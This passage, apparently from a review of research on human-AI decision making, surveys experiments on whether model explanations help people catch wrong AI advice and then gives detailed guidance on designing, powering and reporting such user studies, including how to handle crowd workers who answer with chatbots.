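Schemmer and colleagues used the same kind of reviews and a similar model, which was 86% accurate, but selected cases so that half of the model's advice was wrong. They compared 100 people who saw only the advice with 99 who also saw highlights from LIME. Each person judged 16 reviews, once before seeing the advice and once after. Highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance changed little (71.9% without highlights, 69.5% with).

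This pattern is more encouraging than the one in the worked example, since people corrected more mistakes without clearly losing resistance to bad advice. But the increase in corrections is only just significant (p = 0.05), and final accuracy was 56.3% with highlights and 53.9% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither group clearly did better than it had without advice. The results for confidence are contradictory. According to the text, highlights made people more confident in their answers, but the table shows a larger increase for the group without them.

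*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used the same two measures and found a trade-off closer to the one in the worked example. Explanations that included similar examples raised relative AI reliance by between 0.3 and 32.9 points compared with explanations that only marked important features. They also lowered relative self-reliance by between 1.0 and 24.6 points compared with no explanation. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared directly because the intervals are wide and the baselines differ.

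### People and models of similar ability

Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which their models were about as accurate as people, to give teams a better chance of complementary performance. The main study had 1,626 participants and three tasks: judging the sentiment of beer reviews, judging the sentiment of book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The model was RoBERTa. For the reviews, participants saw highlights from LIME or experts, and for the logic questions they read short written justifications. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, several of the review conditions had 88 to 100 participants, who each judged 50 reviews.

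Teams of a person and a model did better than either alone on every task, but showing people explanations did not significantly improve results over showing them the model's confidence. People accepted the model's advice more often when they saw an explanation, whether the advice was right or wrong. The losses from accepting wrong advice nearly cancelled out the gains from accepting right advice.

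In a pilot study with a simpler model, people could read a favourable opening sentence and miss a negative ending when the highlights marked only the words that supported the model's label. Marking words for both labels reduced this effect. In the main study, the researchers also tried adaptive explanations, which argued only for the model's label when the model was confident and for both labels when it wasn't. People showed signs of responding more appropriately to right and wrong advice, but team accuracy did not improve significantly.

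The choice of task may be part of the reason. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed the sentiment tasks and estimated that the explanations contained very little information that people did not already use, so even someone who used them perfectly could not have gained much. It also found that all three kinds of explanation it examined improved decisions about deceptive hotel reviews, where people know much less to begin with. The paper recommends running a pilot without explanations, so researchers can see what information people miss and choose explanations that supply it.

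### Explanations in sentences

Brihi Joshi and colleagues (2023) tested free-text explanations by two versions of T5 and an early version of GPT-3. People answered a question alone, then read the model's explanation, but not its answer, and could change their own answer. The main measure was how often a wrong answer became right. Few explanations were useful by this standard, and an explanation's similarity to a human-written one poorly predicted whether it helped. This is direct evidence against using such similarity scores to choose explanations for decision support.

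The model's answer was hidden, so any help from the model had to come from the explanation. But an explanation can reveal the answer without stating it, as the leakage tests with T5 showed, so a corrected answer doesn't prove that the person followed the reasoning. Some people may also have noticed their mistake on a second reading, and no comparison group answered the question twice without seeing an explanation.

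Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) tested whether ChatGPT's explanations or search results were more helpful for fact-checking, in experiments with 80 crowd workers. People who read the explanations were about as accurate as those who read search results, and much faster, but they tended to believe ChatGPT when it was wrong. Explaining both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this overreliance, but did not make people significantly more accurate than search results did. Showing explanations and search results together was no better than showing search results alone.

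Equal accuracy in less time is a benefit if a moderator has hundreds of claims to check and mistakes do little harm. But if some of the wrong outputs could do serious damage, average accuracy doesn't show how well people handle those cases, which matter most.

### Contract claims

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues ran an experiment on one of the four datasets they recommend. Participants with legal training read a confidentiality agreement and had seven minutes to decide whether a claim followed from it, contradicted it, or was not mentioned in it. The model was Google's Flan-T5-3B, released in 2022. Each condition had 35 to 40 participants, who judged up to six claims each.

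The researchers used several cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that make people think before they accept advice. Participants had to ask for the model's answer, could do so only after a delay, and could not move on for 90 seconds. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues had found that such features reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. However, participants in that experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an evaluator who chose by ratings would have rejected the most effective designs.

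To make the decisions feel more real, the contract study also gave some participants a role in a law firm, a record of past mistakes, and the option to answer "I don't know". The last three conditions added feedback after each decision. The gap in the table is the difference in F1 score between the model alone and people working with it.

| Condition | Right when model was right | Right when model was wrong | Gap to model |
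|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and confidence | 76.0% | 28.1% | 17.0 |
| With role, record and "I don't know" | 77.3% | 14.3% | 18.5 |
| With feedback as well | 84.2% | 26.9% | 10.7 |
| Feedback and highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% | 9.6 |
| Feedback and influential training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% | 10.0 |

Feedback made the clearest difference. The last three rows isolate the effect of explanations, which reduced the gap by about one point at most. People who saw explanations were right slightly more often when the model was right, and less often when it was wrong. This pattern is familiar, but here it rests on very few model mistakes. The percentages for those cases are consistent with about 7 right answers out of 26 without explanations and 4 out of 27 with highlights.

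Participants answered once before seeing the highlights and again afterwards, so the researchers could also count individual changes. When the model's output was right, 11 people corrected their answer after seeing the highlights, but in 15 cases people who had agreed with the output switched to a wrong answer. People also gave up a right answer in 3 of 8 cases when the model was wrong. The highlights do not seem to have helped people tell which outputs were right.

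People working with the model did at least 9.6 points worse than the model alone in every condition. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suspect that the arrangement itself is at fault, because participants can't judge the model's advice until they have read so much of the contract that they have nearly finished the task.

### Sending only the hard cases to people

In a system with deferral, a second model decides which cases the first model can handle alone and refers the rest to people. The second model might use explanations to detect likely mistakes, and people might use them to see where the first model went wrong.

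Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tested both uses on the contract claims. The best deferral model, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, found only 30% of Flan-T5's mistakes. GPT-4o found 17.5% when given 30 examples, and 15.0% when also given highlights. Adding highlights also lowered the rate for Llama 2, from 10% to 5%. If explanations contain information about when a model is wrong, these deferral models could not use it.

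For the second use, the researchers gave 43 participants claims that Flan-T5 had got wrong and warned them that its answer was probably mistaken. On average, participants rated the explanations' influence between "slight" and "moderate". Several found that the highlights pointed to the right clause even though the model's conclusion was wrong. In such cases, it would be better to tell people that the evidence may be relevant but the conclusion mistaken than to warn them that the model's reasoning is flawed.

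Participants had an F1 score of only 34.2 on these claims. One of the researchers checked 29 answers and decided that the official label was wrong in 11. With corrected labels, the participants' score on the 29 rose from 34.9 to 79.4. The researcher changed a label only after reading a participant's reasoning and agreeing with it, which favours the participants. Even so, a study of bad advice needs to verify its labels first, because the cases that a good model gets wrong are also the ones most likely to be mislabelled.

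If deferral were perfect, people would see only the 11.3% of claims that Flan-T5 got wrong. Even though people score only 34.2 on those claims, the researchers estimate that the combined system would reach 88.7 + 0.113 × 34.2 = 92.6, and that people would spend 14 hours on the test set instead of 123. But a deferral model that finds only 30% of the mistakes would raise the score from 88.7 to about 89.9, before subtracting any correct outputs that it sent to people who then got them wrong. The benefit of deferral therefore depends almost entirely on detecting mistakes reliably, and the researchers did not manage to build a model that does this.

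### Do easier tests predict the result?

Decision experiments are expensive, so prediction tests or ratings would be useful substitutes if they gave the same result. In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues tested whether they do with two online experiments about nutrition. In one, participants predicted what a model would say about the fat content of a meal. In the other, they judged the fat content themselves with the model's help. The task used photographs of food, so the results may not carry over to text.

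Results on the prediction task did not match those on the decision task. Ratings also predicted the decision results poorly, even when they came from the people who made the decisions. In one set of results from this work that Bansal and colleagues list in their review, people alone were right 46% of the time, the model 75%, and people with the model 74%.

A plausible reason for the mismatch is that people have to use the explanation in a prediction task, because it is their main source of information about the model. In a decision task, they can ignore it and either accept the advice or trust their own judgement, so even a clear explanation may have no effect.

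### Whether people can check the answer

Fok and Weld explain these mixed results by arguing that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people verify the advice, which a faithful description of the model's reasoning usually doesn't do. Suppose a model says that a path leads out of a maze. If it draws the path, people can check whether it crosses a wall. A list of the maze's features that influenced the answer may be accurate, but people would still have to solve the maze themselves to know whether the answer is right.

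The same difference exists for text. A highlight on "my" in a hotel review may correctly show what the classifier relied on, but genuine guests also write "my", so the reader can't tell from it whether the review is fake. In a contract, a highlighted clause that forbids sharing information with subcontractors can show the reader whether such sharing is allowed. Fok and Weld argue that most tasks in the literature are more like the hotel reviews, and that no explanation method would make their answers easy to verify.

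In five studies with 731 people, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested how the effort of checking an AI's advice affects overreliance. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze alone, as they could in difficult mazes. They helped little when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow. Higher payment for correct answers also reduced overreliance, which suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it.

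This is good evidence that the effort of checking matters, though a maze is an unusually favourable task, because people can confirm that a path is correct by following it. Few explanations of text provide such proof. A retrieved sentence may refute a claim but come from an unreliable source, and a highlighted clause may have an exception ten pages later. In the contract study, the highlights often pointed to relevant clauses but did not improve decisions, perhaps because the participants had to read so much else to be sure.

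Sources are the closest thing to a visible path for a language model's answer. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions helped because people could notice them without knowing the answer, just as they could notice a path that crosses a wall.

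Sun found a related pattern among people who could use a model's advice, its explanations and the underlying evidence. Those who used the explanations more often tended to report relying more on the AI (correlation 0.26), while those who used the evidence more often tended to report relying on the AI less. A correlation doesn't show whether reading evidence makes people more cautious or cautious people read more evidence. Either way, an evaluator should record which material people open, because a group average combines people who check the evidence with people who don't.

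Another option is to vary when people see explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing arguments for the model's answer only when a user's trust is low. The idea is that users who already trust the model too much don't need another reason to agree, while users about to dismiss good advice may benefit from an argument for it and are likely to read that argument critically.

### The latest evidence

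An earlier meta-analysis, cited in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), found no significant difference in performance between people who got AI advice with explanations and those who got it without. The latest meta-analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 effects from 420 papers on generative AI. Its scope is broader than explained advice and includes tasks such as writing. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers.

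People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In studies that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. The same group's 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older systems, found a gain of 0.64 and a loss of 0.23 on these comparisons. Even with more capable models, then, people still often make a good model's results worse.

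Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI helped people more in studies where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This result and the earlier one, which seem to conflict, come from different comparisons. The earlier meta-analysis compared advice with and without explanations, while Vaccaro and colleagues compared studies that had explanations with other studies that didn't. Those studies may also have differed in their tasks, participants and models. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such differences without correcting for the number of tests, and call the analysis exploratory. Their result also concerns improvement over people alone, which can rise simply because people follow a strong model more often.

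The results also call for caution because they varied greatly between experiments. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people alone, as happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. The finding that teams did worse than their better member comes from 54 experiments. Without the outliers, the effect shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained significant.

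Recent experiments that compare the same advice with and without explanations show smaller effects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people got advice based on more than one type of input, either as a single recommendation or split by type. Explanations written in sentences raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points with the single recommendation and 3.8 with the split one. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice was not detectably different for right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

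*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were meant to be. Of 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction, 24 made more accurate decisions than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with both persuasive versions. This analysis was exploratory, but its result is consistent with Palod and colleagues' finding that people accepted wrong answers most often after reading a one-sided argument.

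For explanations that argue for the model's answer, these newer results largely match what Bansal and colleagues found. People accept more advice but don't get clearly better at rejecting bad advice. Sources and arguments for both sides look more promising because people can check the answer against them. However, the evidence comes from a few experiments, some with small groups, and Si and colleagues found that two-sided explanations did no better than ordinary search results. An experiment on a new explanation of this kind should therefore include one group that gets the sources without any explanation and another that gets only the advice and the model's confidence in it.

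## Running a study whose result can be trusted

Many of the experiments described so far had too few participants to detect the effects being studied, or had no control group that could have ruled out practice as the cause. Researchers can't fix these faults after collecting the data, so they have to prevent them when they design the study. The design choices are much the same whether participants predict a model's outputs, rate its explanations or make decisions with its help.

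### One hypothesis and one primary measure

The claim that "explanations help people" is too vague to test. People might become more accurate, faster or more confident, on all cases or only on those where the model is wrong, and a researcher who measures everything will probably find an improvement somewhere. A testable claim specifies the users, the explanation, the comparison and the measure: "Lawyers who see highlighted clauses judge more contract claims correctly in seven minutes than lawyers who see only the model's answer and confidence." Accuracy is the primary measure here. Other measures can help interpret the result, but they can't replace accuracy if the explanations don't improve it.

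The primary measure has to match the conclusion the researcher hopes to draw. For a study of overreliance, participants' accuracy on the model's wrong outputs is a better measure than their overall accuracy, and the study needs plenty of wrong outputs. Overall accuracy may show almost no difference because opposite effects on right and wrong outputs can cancel out.

### Crowd workers or experts

Crowd workers suit tasks that need no special knowledge, and researchers can recruit hundreds in a day at modest cost. Experts cost more and are harder to find, but testing a claim about lawyers requires participants who can read a contract. Researchers can detect a poor match between participants and task by measuring participants' accuracy without help, which is close to chance if they lack the knowledge and near 100% if the task is too easy.

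A profile on a recruitment site is weak evidence of expertise. For the contract study, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues selected people with a degree in administration and law who worked in legal functions, but some behaved suspiciously in preliminary studies. The researchers therefore added a ten-minute exam with six questions about six contracts. Passing required at least five correct answers, and about 74% passed. Everyone who took the exam received $2.

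Pay should cover the time the task takes. The contract study paid $12.45 an hour. Levy and colleagues paid £11 an hour for their test on reasoning text, with a bonus of £2 for the top half of participants and another £3 for the top quarter. Bonuses encourage effort, but they have to reward performance on the primary measure. A prediction study should therefore reward people for matching the model's output, even when that output is wrong.

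### The same people or separate groups

Testing the same people with and without explanations (a within-person design) usually requires fewer people than comparing separate groups (a between-person design), because differences in ability between people don't add noise to the comparison.

When each participant works both with and without explanations, changes in how people work during the study can distort the comparison. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, the average time per question fell from about 81 seconds to 43 over the session, while accuracy barely changed. If participants had worked without explanations in the first half and with them in the second, the explanations would have seemed to save a great deal of time. Having half the participants start with explanations balances out this practice effect.

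Varying whether participants see explanations first or second doesn't prevent carry-over, where an explanation keeps influencing people after it is gone. Once participants have learned that a classifier relies on "cinema", they will also use that knowledge on the cases without explanations, and the measured gain will shrink. A sign of carry-over is that people do better on the unexplained cases if they saw explanations first. The researcher can then compare only the first half of each participant's session, but that leaves a between-person study with half the data.

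Separate groups of participants are safer for explanations that teach a general rule about the model, while a within-person design suits explanations that each concern a single case. In a between-person study, the groups may differ by chance. Researchers can measure this with a few practice cases without explanations and adjust for it in the analysis. In either design, each case should appear with an explanation for some people and without one for others. Otherwise the easier cases may all end up in one condition.

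### Materials and debriefing

Researchers should choose cases by a rule they can state, check the labels, and keep the layout the same across conditions. Levy and colleagues picked the incorrect options for each question at random from sentences that had no influence on the target, and balanced the position of the correct option. If most correct answers had been option D, people who tended to choose D would have looked skilled. A case that nearly everyone gets wrong is worth rechecking because its label may be wrong, as it often was in the contract study.

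Some studies have to mislead people, for instance by showing them convincing explanations of wrong answers. In the contract study, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues gave participants an imaginary law-firm job and also invented consequences of their past mistakes, such as lawsuits against a client. In some records, a supervisor had also reprimanded the participant for avoiding decisions. People can easily set aside an imaginary job when the study ends, but they may continue to believe a false medical or legal claim that was supported by a fluent argument.

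After the last case, researchers should tell participants which outputs were wrong, give the correct answers, explain why the study needed the wrong ones, and let people withdraw their data. Researchers can warn participants in the consent form that some advice will be wrong, without saying which. The warning probably makes people more cautious than they would be at work, so every group needs the same one.

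### The pilot

A pilot is a small trial that shows whether people understand the instructions, how long they take, and whether their performance leaves room for improvement. In the pilot for the contract study, five participants each judged two claims without help, one about a short contract and one about a longer contract. All five judged the first correctly, and four judged the second correctly. This high accuracy was one reason the main study had a seven-minute limit.

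Pilot participants should come from the same source as those in the main study. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a study of people who answer surveys with language models, ran an in-person pilot with 88 student volunteers. The students didn't browse other websites during the survey, but later online participants often did.

A pilot is too small to estimate how much an explanation helps. With 50 judgements per condition and accuracy around 60%, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so a pilot could easily show a large gain even if the explanation is useless.

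### How many judgements

Hong and Roth's participants predicted GPT-4's answers with an accuracy of 0.614 without explanations and 0.634 with them, on 700 judgements each. If all the judgements were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.026

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain of 0.02, from about −0.03 to 0.07, so the data are compatible with the explanations doing slight harm or helping a good deal.

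To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.02 at the 5% significance level, a study would need this many judgements per condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.614 × 0.386 + 0.634 × 0.366) / 0.02² ≈ 9,200

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because the gain is squared, larger gains need far fewer judgements. A gain of 10 points from the same starting accuracy would need about 350 per condition. Researchers should therefore calculate the sample size from the smallest gain that would matter to users. In a study with 700 judgements per condition, only an observed gain above 5 points would be significant, so if the true gain were 2 points, any significant gain would be more than twice the true gain.

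Judgements by the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the number of judgements needed:

design effect = 1 + (judgements per person − 1) × within-person correlation

With 25 judgements per person and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. The table applies the same correlation to the target of 9,200 independent judgements.

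| Judgements per person | Design effect | Judgements per condition | People per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 11,040 | 2,208 |
| 25 | 2.2 | 20,240 | 810 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 54,740 | 547 |

Increasing the number of judgements each person makes from 25 to 100 reduces the number of people needed by only about a third. However many judgements each person makes, the study needs at least 460 people per condition (9,200 × 0.05).

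The correlation varies from task to task. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, individual scores on 50 questions had a standard deviation of 8.6 points, compared with about 6.4 from chance alone. This implies a correlation of only about 0.02, but hardly anyone could do the task. The correlation is likely to be higher on tasks where skill matters more.

Pairing can reduce the sample size a study needs. If the same people judge the same cases before and after seeing an explanation, most answers will stay the same, and only the changes contribute noise. If one answer in ten changes, about 2,000 pairs are enough to detect a gain of 0.02, before any allowance for clustering. Hong and Roth used a paired design, so the uncertainty of their result may be smaller than the calculation above suggests. But even with one change in ten, 700 pairs would give a 95% interval that just includes zero, and pairing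 doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of a second attempt.

### Participants who use a language model

Online participants can now paste a question into a chatbot and submit its answer. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk and recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. They suspected someone of using a language model if the person copied survey text and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted it. This applied to 8% of the 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. The groups are small and nobody knows who used a model, but a gap this wide is a good reason to avoid Mechanical Turk.

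Other estimates differ widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a preprint in which a detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from another. Prolific funded the work and built the detector. Zulkey (2024) reports that a third of online survey takers said they had used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, saw up to 45% of participants copy or paste text. That figure is an upper limit because people also copy and paste for other reasons.

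The estimates measure different things. Someone who has used ChatGPT for one survey may not use it for the next, and a detector that examines only the text will miss AI-written answers that read like a person's. For an ordinary survey on a well-run platform, a reasonable guess for AI use seems to be between a few per cent and 10 per cent. All these figures come from surveys and written answers, and participants may be less tempted to use AI for multiple-choice predictions. The figures are also at least a year old or of uncertain date, and agents that can complete a survey in the browser have since become widely available.

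Even a few such participants can distort a study of explanations, because language models often learn more from explanations than people do. Suppose an explanation improves people's scores by 2 points and language models' scores by 15. If 8% of participants use a model to do the task, the study will show an average gain of about 3 points instead of 2.

Some popular ways of catching these participants work badly. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen signs of language model use, and 63.6% of the 44 listed unusually fast completion as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspects were not faster, with a median time of 607 seconds against 372 for everyone else, though the difference was not significant. They also did worse on a simple comprehension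 question (67.4% correct against 90.9%), perhaps because they used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest.

Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were then useless, for example "yes" in reply to an open question. Asking people not to use AI takes little effort and probably helps a little. On Prolific, four of 50 people were suspected of using AI without such a request and nobody was with it, but these numbers are too small to be sure. Prolific's advice to researchers cites a study in which a request that gave reasons lowered use from 10.9% to 7.1%. Researchers can also record pasting and ask participants at the end whether they used AI, with a promise that the answer won't affect payment. The consent form has to mention the recording, as Xu and Malkin's did.

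### Attention checks and exclusions

Levy and colleagues added three questions that had an instruction to select a particular option in place of the target sentence, and they excluded anyone who failed two or more. Eighty of 84 people passed. This check catches people who click at random, but a language model can pass it, and so can someone who skims everything else. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues used a check that fits the task better. Before judging a claim, participants had to answer a multiple-choice question about the contract, which anyone who had read it could do. They needed 1.2 attempts on average.

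The checks used to exclude careless participants should be the same in every group. For example, only the group with explanations can answer a question about which words the explanation highlighted. Excluding people who get it wrong would remove careless people from that group alone, and the explanations would seem to improve accuracy. If one group loses many more people than the other, the groups being compared are no longer similar.

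Researchers also need to fix their exclusion rules before they see the results. If they can decide afterwards whether to remove answers given in under 5, 10 or 20 seconds, they have three chances of finding a significant difference. Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers to publish their rules and compare the results before and after exclusions, since any filter meant to catch participants who use language models will remove some honest people and miss some users. For the same reason, suspicion alone is a poor reason to refuse payment, and Xu and Malkin paid all their participants.

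Preregistration makes these commitments public. After the pilot but before the main study, researchers file a dated plan with the hypothesis, primary measure, sample size, exclusion rules and main analysis, as Levy and colleagues did. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) registered two primary outcomes and three ways of detecting AI use for their trial of AI use in online studies, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*. Preregistration doesn't fix a weak design, and researchers may depart from the plan for good reasons, but readers can see which analyses were added after it was filed.

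### People and cases in the analysis

An ordinary comparison of percentages treats 700 judgements as if 700 people had each judged a different case. A mixed-effects model accounts for who made each judgement and which case it concerned. It estimates the chance of a correct answer from the condition (with or without an explanation), the person's ability and the case's difficulty. The condition is a fixed effect because the researcher is interested in those specific conditions. People and cases are random effects, so the model treats them as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each population varies. If there are enough data, the model should also let the benefit of the explanation vary between people and between cases.

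Many studies include people as a random effect but leave out cases. The result then applies to new people judging the same cases, while the conclusion is usually about new cases as well. Levy and colleagues found that participants did 16.9 points better on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text than on Qwen-3's (p < 0.001), but their analysis included a random effect only for participants. There were about 25 questions for each language model. If the share of people who answered correctly varied between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, the choice of questions alone would give the difference a standard error of about 7 points, and recruiting ten times as many people would not reduce it. A gap of 16.9 points would probably still hold with new questions, but with much less certainty than the p value suggests.

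Every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If explanations have no effect and a researcher runs seven independent tests at the 5% level, one for each kind of question, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The Šidák correction, which Xu and Malkin used, keeps that chance at 5% by lowering the threshold for each test, in this case to 1 − 0.95^(1/7), or about 0.007. A single primary measure needs no correction, which is another reason to choose one.

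### No evidence of an effect, or evidence of none

A result that isn't significant does not show that an explanation is useless. To support that conclusion, researchers can use an equivalence test. They first decide how small a difference would be too small to matter, say 5 points either way. If the whole 90% confidence interval then lies between −5 and 5 points, they can conclude at the 5% level that any effect is smaller than that. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at 5%.)

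If measured accuracy is 0.02 higher with explanations, and each condition has 700 independent judgements, the 90% interval for the gain runs from about −0.02 to 0.06. It includes zero, so there is no good evidence that explanations helped, but it also extends beyond 0.05, so a gain large enough to matter remains possible. With 2,800 judgements per condition and the same accuracies, the interval would run from about 0.00 to 0.04, and the researchers could rule out a gain of 0.05. They have to set this margin in advance, based on what users would notice or what the explanation costs to produce, because almost any result looks equivalent to zero if the margin is wide enough.

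### What to report

A reader can judge a study if the report includes:

- the hypothesis, the primary measure, the registered plan and any departures from it;
- who took part, where the researchers found them, how they checked relevant knowledge, and what participants earned per hour;
- how the researchers assigned people to conditions, and exactly what each group saw and in what order;
- how they chose the cases and checked the labels, and how many of the model's outputs were wrong;
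- the number of people, cases and judgements per condition, with the calculation behind them;
- exclusions in each group with reasons, suspected use of language models, and the main result with and without the excluded data;
- the result for each condition with a confidence interval, separately for right and wrong outputs, and every other test the researchers ran;
- the random effects in the analysis, and the anonymised individual judgements if participants agreed to share them;
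- what participants consented to, and what the researchers told them afterwards.
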